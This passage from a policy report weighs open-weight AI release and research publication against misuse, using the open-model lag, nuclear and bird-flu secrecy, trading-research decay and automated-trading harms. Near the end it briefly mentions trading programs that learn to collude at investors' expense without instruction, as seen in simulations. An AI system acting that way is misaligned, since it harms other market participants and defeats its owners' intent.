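By this method, the best open-weight model was about three months behind at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights became public on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

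Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI put the average lag for early 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software and might favor open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The lag is longer for cyberattacks, where it matters more for security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the institute's July estimate as four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June.

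The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions.

All these figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. A company may have a capability internally for months before releasing a model that has it, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best existing models than these figures show.

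### What a few months can buy

Many software flaws can be repaired in a few months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the restricted release gave those defenders a head start, during which they found the 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction was useful.

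Finding a flaw does not protect users until they have the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix before users can install it may help an attacker. A four-month head start is much more useful to a company that can update every customer's software in a week than to a hospital that updates its machines once a year. These examples do not show whether defenders gain more than attackers in the end.

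Biological threats are harder to defend against than software attacks, because people's immune systems cannot be updated like software. A four-month delay would help if governments used it to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stockpile protective equipment, but otherwise it would only postpone the danger.

Even a short delay can be valuable when the possible harm is large. Ryan Greenblatt's very uncertain estimate, described earlier, was that open-weight models able to help make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model four months later anyway, a developer who withheld one would prevent about four months' worth of those deaths:

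100,000 × 4/12 ≈ 33,000

The developer's delay would not save all 100,000 lives, because the competitor's release would end the protection. But saving 33,000 lives would still be a very good reason to wait. If a model only made phishing emails slightly more convincing, the same delay might not justify the loss to honest users.

### Findings that would change minds

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models, and with enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate, would be especially useful. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Supporters of open access should take such a result seriously. If the new trial found, with little uncertainty, that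 AI barely changed novices' success rate, and people with some training gained no more than novices, supporters of restriction should worry less about this route to a pandemic.

If the lag shrank to two weeks, withholding a model would hurt honest users and provide very little protection, unless all the leading developers withheld theirs. If it grew to two years, defenders would have time for slow work such as replacing old hospital equipment, and the case for restriction would be much stronger. A rebuilding experiment in which agents had to find their own training data would show whether keeping data private slows people trying to rebuild a model.

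The value of graded access depends on how much misuse a closed model's safeguards prevent compared with having none. The participants' experience in 2025 suggested that bad actors could sometimes get the same help from a hosted model as from downloaded weights. If that is still so, vetting users of the hosted version mostly inconveniences honest people. If hosts now reliably refuse harmful requests, releasing the weights of a comparable model adds more risk than it did then.

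Records of actual crimes would be the most direct evidence. Investigators could report whether an offender used an open-weight model, what it contributed, and whether a search engine or a closed model would have worked as well. A few well-documented cases in which the model was decisive should persuade supporters of openness more than any benchmark. An absence of cases would be weaker evidence, since misuse may go unseen, as it may have with GPT-2.

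## Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more

Publishing research that helps attackers may also help defenders. A paper on how fraudsters imitate customers' voices can help a bank change its checks, but it can also help fraudsters imitate voices better. Whether publication makes the public safer depends on whether it helps defenders or attackers more.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for judging whether publication helps defenders or attackers more. In international relations, the offence-defence balance means how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. They apply the term to knowledge. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as faster science and economic growth, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

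### What each side gains

Whether a paper helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on what each would know without it. Attackers gain little from publication if they would discover the same thing alone or hear it from other attackers, and defenders gain little if they would find it out anyway. Large technology companies often have to deal with the misuse of AI, and a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers who might well make the discovery themselves. A paper may therefore teach criminals more than it teaches the company. Warnings are most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a tool, defenders have probably thought of it.

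Researchers often argue that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to set a common rule, but a laboratory with no influence over the others still needs to know how long its own restraint would delay publication.

An attacker must also be able to understand the paper and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mainly helps capable groups that would not have thought of it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. Leaving out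 the code therefore holds back less skilled attackers and defenders alike, at least until somebody else writes it.

Some knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. A description of how a detector works helps defenders, but it also shows attackers what to avoid. A market manipulator, for example, can practise against a published manipulation detector. Other knowledge helps only one side. Plans for a centrifuge that enriches uranium can help a country build a bomb, but they don't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

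Defenders also need a remedy, which may not exist. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, there was still no vaccine against HIV. Even a good remedy has to reach the people at risk. A website's operator can protect every user by changing its code once, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand, building by building.

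### Harm prevented and harm enabled

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a payment app. A few criminals already know about it and use it to steal $1 million a month. If she says nothing, the thefts will continue for two years, until the company retires the app. If she publishes, more criminals will learn of the flaw and thefts will rise to $3 million a month, then stop when the company fixes it.

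Publication therefore prevents $1 million of theft for each month after the repair and enables an extra $2 million for each month before it. If the repair takes *m* months:

harm prevented = $1 million × (24 − *m*)

harm enabled = $2 million × *m*

| Time to repair | Harm prevented | Harm enabled | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $22 million | $4 million | $18 million less stolen |
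| 8 months | $16 million | $16 million | No difference |
| 12 months | $12 million | $24 million | $12 million more stolen |

Publishing is a good idea if the company needs two months to repair the flaw and a bad one if it needs a year. Telling the company privately and publishing after the repair would be better still. If the repair takes two months, this prevents the same $22 million of theft without enabling any, provided nobody else learns of the flaw in the meantime.

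The answer also depends on whether criminals already know about the flaw. If every criminal able to exploit it already knew, publication would enable no extra theft, so it would be justified even if it led only to a slow repair. Keeping the flaw secret would do no harm if no criminal knew about it or would ever find out.

A repair also has to work well. If it stopped only half the thefts, criminals would still steal $1.5 million a month, more than before the researcher published. Publishing would then do harm no matter how quickly the repair came.

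### Why software flaws are a special case

People who find software flaws tend to publish them, usually after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often improves security because the maker can release a patch, which is code that repairs the flaw. The maker can often write the patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and much software updates itself. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

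AI researchers borrowed this way of thinking in 2019. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who released their own copy of GPT-2, used the same comparison to criticise OpenAI, because the delay before disclosing a software flaw is often only about a month. A month is long enough for software because the maker uses it to write a patch, but OpenAI could not write a patch for people's readiness to believe a fluent news article.

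Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the software rule carries over to AI, mainly because people who misuse AI often exploit social habits instead of faulty code. They can do this because AI systems can do things that normally take a person, such as speaking, writing or trading shares. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with a software update. Warning the public can also do harm, because people who learn to distrust what they hear may stop believing things that are true.

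Software that detects AI-generated material might help, but attackers can adapt to it. Grover's developers, whose fake-news model was mentioned earlier, also built a detector. When they used it to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Detecting cloned voices would require somebody to monitor telephone calls and pay for the computing, and the system would sometimes flag genuine callers.

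Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in computer security. They reach this by argument and example, without counting cases. They also group together quite different weaknesses. For example, a bank can order its staff to call back before making any large transfer, which is much closer to a software patch than teaching millions of people to doubt a familiar voice.

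Since then, software has come to look like a less safe model for disclosure. In 2026, as described earlier, Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than they could repair them, and the Firefox experiment showed that attackers can learn from a patch before users install it.

In the payment-app example, suppose users take a month to install the update and thefts triple during that month. Telling the company privately would then enable $2 million of theft and prevent $21 million. That would still be by far the best choice, but it might not be if users took a year to update.

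Neither result shows whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more overall. Researchers would have to count both the attacks it enabled and the attacks it prevented, but there is no record of attacks that never happened.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to organise physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep their results from the dictatorships.

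In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes how the attempt failed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay publication. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because it expected others to publish first and thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. In April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. According to Weart, this paper led to officially supported research in Britain and Germany. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

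American physicists had more success in 1940. In February Szilard held back his calculations for a reactor. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could sustain a chain reaction. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process, because they had not noticed its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a voluntary committee that reviewed papers for the journals. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication".

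Two reports on the discovery of plutonium stayed secret for about five years. The journal *Physical Review* received them in January and March 1941 and printed them in April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). By then the government itself had published a good deal about plutonium, and the president of the American Physical Society thought further delay "would do actual harm" to research.

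The framework supports withholding these papers. Nobody had an adequate defence against a nuclear bomb, so publication could not have helped defenders much. Breit's committee could also still circulate sensitive papers to a small number of scientists.

It is less clear how much difference the secrecy made. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

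Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reasons to doubt this. They recalculated the wartime measurements of graphite, the form of carbon that both countries tested. The German graphite contained more boron than any the Americans considered, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. By their corrected figures, the German graphite absorbed neutrons nearly twice as strongly as the purest American graphite. A German physicist found the boron in 1941, but the army decided the following February that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans had found an unusually pure coke, made from Pennsylvania oil, to use as raw material, while Germany was short of coke even for steel.

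Fermi's measurement might have encouraged German physicists to keep looking for better graphite. But if Park and colleagues are right, Germany lacked the coke to make it, so keeping the measurement secret mattered less than Weart supposed. Their analysis does not cover Turner's plutonium paper, which may have been the more valuable secret.

Secrecy also drew attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb and noting that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. But a government looking for signs of a secret programme could have noticed the missing papers, as Flerov did.

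### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on altered versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets to estimate how a virus would spread among people.

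The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, wanted the journals to publish the findings without details that would help someone make such a virus. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that a meeting of 22 experts at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board changed its mind in March after looking at revised papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's after some corrections.

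NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the members disagreed about how much publication would help attackers and defenders. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, but the minority thought Fouchier's paper could be used for harm immediately. The majority also expected health officials to benefit from knowing which mutations to look for in wild viruses, while the minority replied that surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

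The board also wanted a way to share sensitive details only with people who had a legitimate need for them, but it had no workable method to recommend. IBBIS now provides a similar system for the protein-design paper described earlier.

Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* on 22 June, according to Science News' *Designer Flu* (2012), so the journals had held the details back for only a few months. Flu researchers separately agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

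The findings had a practical use the following year. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) describes an outbreak in Cambodia in which 26 people caught H5N1 and 14 died. Investigators recognised some of the mutations from the laboratory studies, and the World Health Organization began work on a matching vaccine. The quick response may have brought a vaccine at least a month closer. But the virus turned out not to spread between people, so nobody can show that the response prevented a pandemic.

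Adam and colleagues conclude that the promised benefits had not materialised and that the risks remained. One reason is that the same mutations did not make a more recent strain transmissible between ferrets, so finding them in a wild virus may not mean much. Their article describes bioterrorism as a threat but reports no attack that used the papers. That gives some support to the case for publication, but five years without an attack is weak evidence about a rare disaster. If publication raised the chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people by only 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, even though most decades would pass without any harm.

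### Openness as a defence

Some researchers argue that openness helps defenders, because people cannot prepare for an attack they know nothing about. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and help others counter it. They thought malicious people could easily build their own model, so keeping Grover secret would mainly hold back defenders. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, gave a similar reason for releasing his team's language model in full.

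Shevlane and Dafoe discuss work by the legal scholar Peter Swire that helps to show when this argument is strong. Swire argues that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of them can fix them. An army has less reason to publish a map of its minefields, since outsiders could teach it little about improving them. Openness is most useful when many outsiders are able and willing to help with the defence. It can also put pressure on a company to fix a known flaw it would otherwise leave alone.

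The usual reply is that openness protects people only if defenders act in time. Publishing the flaw in the payment app does more harm than good if the repair takes longer than eight months. *Gain-of-Function Research* cites critics of the bird flu papers, who likewise argued that international surveillance was too weak to detect a pandemic virus "before it is too late". Even in Cambodia, where officials moved fast, a matched vaccine would have taken at least three to six months to roll out. Replacing a broken encryption method everywhere is also slow.

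This reply is convincing when a fix would take a long time or nobody is responsible for providing one. It is much weaker when a company can repair its product in a week and has been putting it off. Researchers who justify a risky release by saying it helps defenders should therefore be able to name the people who will act on it and estimate how long they will need. If those people are few and known, the researchers can tell them before publishing.

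### Why people still disagree

People who accept the framework can still disagree about what to publish. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) suggests that most of these disagreements come from different beliefs about the world, though some people value openness for its own sake.

People who mainly fear misuse will be more willing to withhold a paper than people who mainly fear that a few rich companies and countries will control AI. The framework cannot show which danger is worse, because it includes only the harm from deliberate attacks.

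People also disagree about whether withholding research works. Sceptics expect another group to publish the same result soon, while supporters think even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. This disagreement is easier to settle with evidence, such as how quickly others reproduce a result and what defenders do in the meantime.

Expectations about future AI matter too. A person who thought GPT-2 was harmless could still have wanted OpenAI to practise restraint, so that researchers would have good procedures ready when more dangerous systems arrived. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to judge a whole line of work, not only the current paper. Critics of OpenAI's caution had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but by the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, other researchers were already building models that gave users more control.

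## Who gains when trading research is published

When a journal publishes a paper on predicting share prices, researchers can compare prices before and after publication. If traders act on the paper, the pattern it describes should become less profitable.

### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 predictors from 80 studies in finance, accounting and economics journals. The predictors are features of a company or its shares that seemed to forecast returns. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising.

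For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that looked best and selling short the fifth that looked worst. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. They compared returns during the years each original study covered with returns between then and publication, a gap that averaged nearly five years, and with returns after publication.

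The average return was 0.58% a month in the original years. It was 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1% a month would therefore earn:

new data, before publication: 1% × (1 − 0.26) = 0.74%

after publication: 1% × (1 − 0.58) = 0.42%

On $10,000, the monthly profit before trading costs falls from $100 to $74 and then to $42. These declines, 26% and 58% from the original $100, come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record. The simple averages, 0.40% and 0.26% a month, give similar declines of 31% and 55%.

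McLean and Pontiff attribute 32 percentage points of the decline, the difference between 58 and 26, to traders who learned from the papers. A researcher who tries many ideas and publishes the one that worked best has probably been lucky as well as right. But the part of the return that came from luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the paper. Luck can therefore explain at most the 26 points lost before publication, and perhaps less, because some traders had probably seen drafts by then.

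Other evidence fits this account. Trading volume in the affected shares was 18.7% higher after publication. Short sellers already bet slightly more against shares predicted to do badly than against those predicted to do well, and this difference roughly tripled after publication. Returns also held up better for shares that were risky or expensive to trade, where one would expect informed traders to trade least.

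Trading became cheaper over the same decades, which could have reduced the returns even if no one had read the research. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff removed effects common to all predictors in the same month. Returns were still 53% lower after publication.

None of this required free access. Most finance journals charge for subscriptions, which a large fund can easily afford. The study therefore measures the effect of making knowledge public, but provides little evidence about making it free.

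### Publication or cheaper trading

Later researchers mostly agree that returns fell but disagree about how much of the decline publication caused. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) confirmed a significant drop in returns after publication for 72 predictors. Newer predictors lost more, and the year of publication was the best guide to the size of the drop. That could mean traders had become quicker to use new research, or researchers had become more likely to publish lucky results.

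*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds that luck accounts for the smaller part of a decline of about 50%. It treats 38 percentage points of that decline as a real drop in what investors could expect to earn, though publication may not have caused the drop.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) most directly challenge the idea that publication causes a predictor's returns to fall, in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*. They had a computer build about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without using any theory, and select those that had predicted returns in the same years as each published predictor. Afterwards, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the computer-generated ratios kept 51%. If journal readers had caused the decline, the unpublished ratios should have done better.

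They also tested whether a general change over time could explain the decline. Once they allowed for a general drop after 2004, when information technology was changing markets, most predictors showed almost no further decline after the original data ended. The exception was predictors originally explained as a reward for taking risk, for which the extra decline was too uncertain to rely on.

This weakens the case for blaming publication but does not refute it. The computer mostly found themes that academics also published, such as the poor returns of companies that issue many new shares. Traders who learned about that theme from a journal would have traded many of the shares that the computer's ratios picked out, which would have reduced the returns from those ratios too.

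In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) studied 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 markets. The returns from trading on these predictors fell reliably after publication only in the United States, although people in all 39 countries could read the papers. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading separate the markets, making it hard for well-informed investors to correct prices everywhere. If so, a paper changes prices only where enough of its readers can trade on it cheaply.

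For anyone hoping to profit from published research today, the size of the remaining returns matters more than why returns fell. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) calculated the median monthly return on about 200 published predictors.

| Shares included | Up to the end of 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger companies only | 0.26% | 0.07% |

The bottom row covers roughly the 3,000 largest companies, whose shares a big investor can buy in quantity. Since 2006, trading these shares on the typical predictor has earned $7 a month per $10,000, and even modest trading costs would use up that gain. Chen and Welch attribute the decline to publication and to cheaper, faster trading. They add that newer methods, such as using machine learning to combine many predictors, may still earn something.

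### Who benefits when the profit shrinks

When trading profits disappear after research is published, savers can gain some of what traders lose. Suppose a share is worth $20 but sells for $21 because investors are too optimistic about the company. A saver who buys it overpays by $1. If a paper teaches traders to recognise such shares, their short selling might lower the price to $20.40, and the next saver would overpay by only 40 cents, even if she had never read the paper.

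The traders who correct the price are mostly professionals. Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu link the decline in returns after publication to increased trading by institutions. McLean, Pontiff and Reilly (2025), in *Taking sides on return predictability*, combined 193 predictors into a single forecast and checked which of nine kinds of market participant traded in line with it. Short sellers and companies dealing in their own shares did, while retail investors tended to trade against it.

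Institutions as a whole also did badly on this test. That does not necessarily contradict Calluzzo and colleagues, because a few quick institutions can move a price while many slower ones ignore the research.

So the case for letting everyone read research is weaker here if it promises that everyone will profit. Its better promise is fairer prices.

### Trading on GPT-4's reading of the news

Researchers can test the same question with a tool such as a language model. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. Their version was trained only on data up to September 2021, so its training data could not have included what happened next. They asked the model whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, with "uncertain" as a third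 option.

One headline said that the health insurer Cigna had given up trying to acquire its rival Humana and would buy back its own shares. A commercial scoring system rated this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance to be bought out at a high price.

The strategy bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. If the news came out overnight, the strategy traded when the market opened. By then the price had usually jumped, so the strategy made money only if the price kept moving in the same direction. It earned an average of 34 basis points (0.34%) a day. With $10,000 of shares bought and another $10,000 sold short, that is $34 a day, of which $26 came from the short sales.

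These figures exclude trading costs. The strategy replaced nearly all its holdings every day, with turnover of about 190%, so its daily return after costs was roughly 34 basis points minus 1.9 times the cost of buying and later selling a share.

| Cost of buying and selling | Daily cost to the strategy | Left from 34 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| 10 basis points | 19 | 15 |
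| 20 basis points | 38 | −4 |

A trading cost of 20 basis points, or $2 on a $1,000 purchase, turns a highly profitable strategy into a losing one. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs could exploit it, such as market makers, which are firms that continually offer to buy and sell. A large order would also move the price against the trader, especially in small companies, where the drift was strongest.

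The profit also became less dependable. The usual measure of this is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by how much returns vary.

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio, before costs |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of language models may have contributed to the decline. If many traders ask similar models about the same headline, their orders move the price to the level implied by the models' answers, leaving no profit for those who trade later. They call the evidence suggestive, and the dates support that caution. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but more than half of the decline in the table came between late 2021 and 2022. Some professionals may have used earlier language models by then, but the public's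 use of ChatGPT cannot explain that part of the decline. The first figure also covers only three months, so chance could account for much of it.

### The same tool in different hands

Anyone with a subscription could enter headlines into GPT-4, so differences in who profited must come mostly from something other than access to the model. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared funds that adopted generative AI with funds that did not. Hedge funds (private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people) that adopted it earned 2% to 4% more a year. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. An earlier draft of the paper found no significant gain for smaller, younger or less active hedge funds either.

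The funds' gains have been attributed partly to their AI staff. A well-staffed fund can test hundreds of prompts, combine the model's answers with data it has bought, and trade at low cost. A retail investor who asks the same model about one headline has only that answer to go on.

Even the funds' advantage may not last. According to *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), AI-driven hedge funds did much better than others in the early years, after adjusting for risk, but most of the difference disappeared as AI investing grew. AI funds' returns also moved together more than those of other funds, as one would expect if many of them were finding the same opportunities.

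### Profits and losses in India

India's market regulator has unusually complete figures on which traders make money and which lose it. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, studied equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of shares or a share index. Nearly all the individuals traded options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell at a fixed price until a certain date and often expire worthless.

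In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individual derivatives traders lost money after costs, based on data from 7.9 million people at 15 large brokers, about 90% of all individuals in the market. Before costs, one trader's gain in derivatives is roughly another's loss. On that basis, individuals as a group lost ₹722 billion, while proprietary traders made ₹445 billion and foreign portfolio investors, mostly overseas funds, made ₹139 billion.

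In the two years to March 2026, about 99% of the proprietary and foreign traders' profits before costs went to what the study calls "algo entities".

| Group | Algo entities | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary traders | ₹895 billion profit | ₹10 billion profit |
| Foreign portfolio investors | ₹447 billion profit | ₹3 billion profit |
| Individuals | ₹517 billion loss | ₹1,184 billion loss |

An algo entity is any trader that placed at least one algorithmic order during the year, so the profits of algo entities did not necessarily come from algorithms. If a firm's staff placed 10,000 orders by hand and its program placed one, all of the firm's profit would count as the profit of an algo entity.

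The firms that use algorithms also differ in other ways. The ten proprietary firms with the highest turnover earned about three-quarters of all proprietary profits in the year to March 2026. Firms of that size can pay for fast connections, expensive data and skilled staff, and they would probably do better than a person with a phone even if everybody had to trade by hand. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, a researcher would need to compare similar firms with and without one, or follow firms before and after they adopted one. Patankar and Rath did neither, and they state that their analysis does not establish cause and effect.

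The bottom row of the table is a further reason for doubt, because individuals marked as algo entities also lost heavily. They made up about 15% of individual traders in the year to March 2026 and accounted for 30% of individuals' losses over the two years. But the label includes people whose broker's software closed their positions automatically at the end of the day, so these losses are not good evidence against algorithms either.

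The Indian figures show how unequal the starting positions are, but they do not measure the effect of publication, because they include no data on what the traders had read. In each of the four years to March 2025, between 90% and 92% of individuals lost money, even as chatbots became common and much trading research was free online. The share later fell to 87.7% as a fifth of the traders left, so the improvement may reflect who stayed more than how well they traded. India has since introduced rules for the programs that retail investors use, but these rules cannot give them the capital or speed of a large firm.

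### Why funds keep their methods secret

A fund that finds a profitable pattern has a strong incentive to keep it secret. Suppose it earns 1% a month on $100 million, or $1 million. If publication alone cut the return by 32%, McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of investors trading on what they read, the fund would lose $320,000 a month and gain only some prestige. According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, decay in returns is a serious worry for investors who trade on published research, but much less of one for those whose own ideas leak out slowly.

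Patents offer trading funds little help, because a fund would have to publish its method to get one and could rarely tell whether a rival was using it. So funds rely on secrecy, employment contracts and, if those fail, the courts.

The prosecution of Sergey Aleynikov shows how much a firm may have at stake. In 2009 he was a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, earning $400,000 a year, when a start-up offered him more than $1 million a year to help build a competing high-speed trading system. On his last day at the bank he sent more than 500,000 lines of its trading code to a server in Germany. A federal jury convicted him in 2010. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), an appeals court overturned the conviction because the laws he was charged under did not cover what he took, and Congress amended the trade-secrets law later that year. New York State then prosecuted him under its own law,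 and the state's highest court upheld a conviction in 2018.

Someone who discovers a profitable trading pattern can trade on it or publish it, and the most profitable discoveries are the least likely to be published. Published strategies are therefore probably worse, on average, than the ones funds keep secret. Retail investors have reason to doubt a supposedly excellent strategy that its inventor gives away online.

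### An edge wears out, but an attack may not

A trading edge, an advantage that lets a trader profit, wears out for a reason that doesn't apply to many dangerous methods. These studies therefore don't show that publication eventually makes every powerful method harmless.

Suppose a share is worth $21 and sells for $20. Each trader who buys it pushes up the price and leaves less profit for the next, until the price reaches $21 and no profit remains. A thousand readers of the same paper cannot make much more in total from that share than ten could, because they are competing for the same dollar.

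Suppose a paper explains how to break into the computers of a certain kind of hospital. A criminal who uses it against one hospital leaves the others just as vulnerable. If each attack costs a hospital $1 million, ten readers who each attack a different hospital cause $10 million in damage, and a thousand cause $1 billion. The total harm grows with the number of people who use the method, while the total profit from a trading edge soon stops growing as more traders use it.

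Attacks can also stop working, but usually because somebody works to stop them, as the company did in the earlier payment app example. Heavy use may speed this up by alerting the defenders, though only after people have suffered losses. Where no remedy exists, as with some viruses, an attack may never stop working.

Spoofing takes place in a market, but it works more like an attack than like ordinary trading. A trader who buys an underpriced share moves its price closer to what the share is worth, whereas a spoofer makes money by pushing the price away from that value. More spoofers would not make prices more accurate, and the method can keep working until exchanges catch them or other traders learn to ignore their orders.

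## How automated trading can be misused

A trading program can do harm even when its owner is honest. Discussions of AI in finance often fail to separate three dangers that have different causes. First, a person can use a program to deceive other traders. Second, programs that learn by trial and error can learn to make more money at other investors' expense, although nobody instructed them to. Third, many programs can react to the same event in the same way and at the same time, turning ordinary selling into a crash.

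| Harm | Does anyone intend it? | Where people have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation | Yes | Real markets, with criminal convictions |
| Learned collusion | No | Simulated financial markets |
| Similar reactions | No | Simulations, with mixed evidence from real markets |

### Navinder Sarao's spoofing program

Navinder Sarao traded from his home in west London as the only employee of his own company. He dealt mainly in the E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. The E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 American shares, and each contract is worth 50 times the index.

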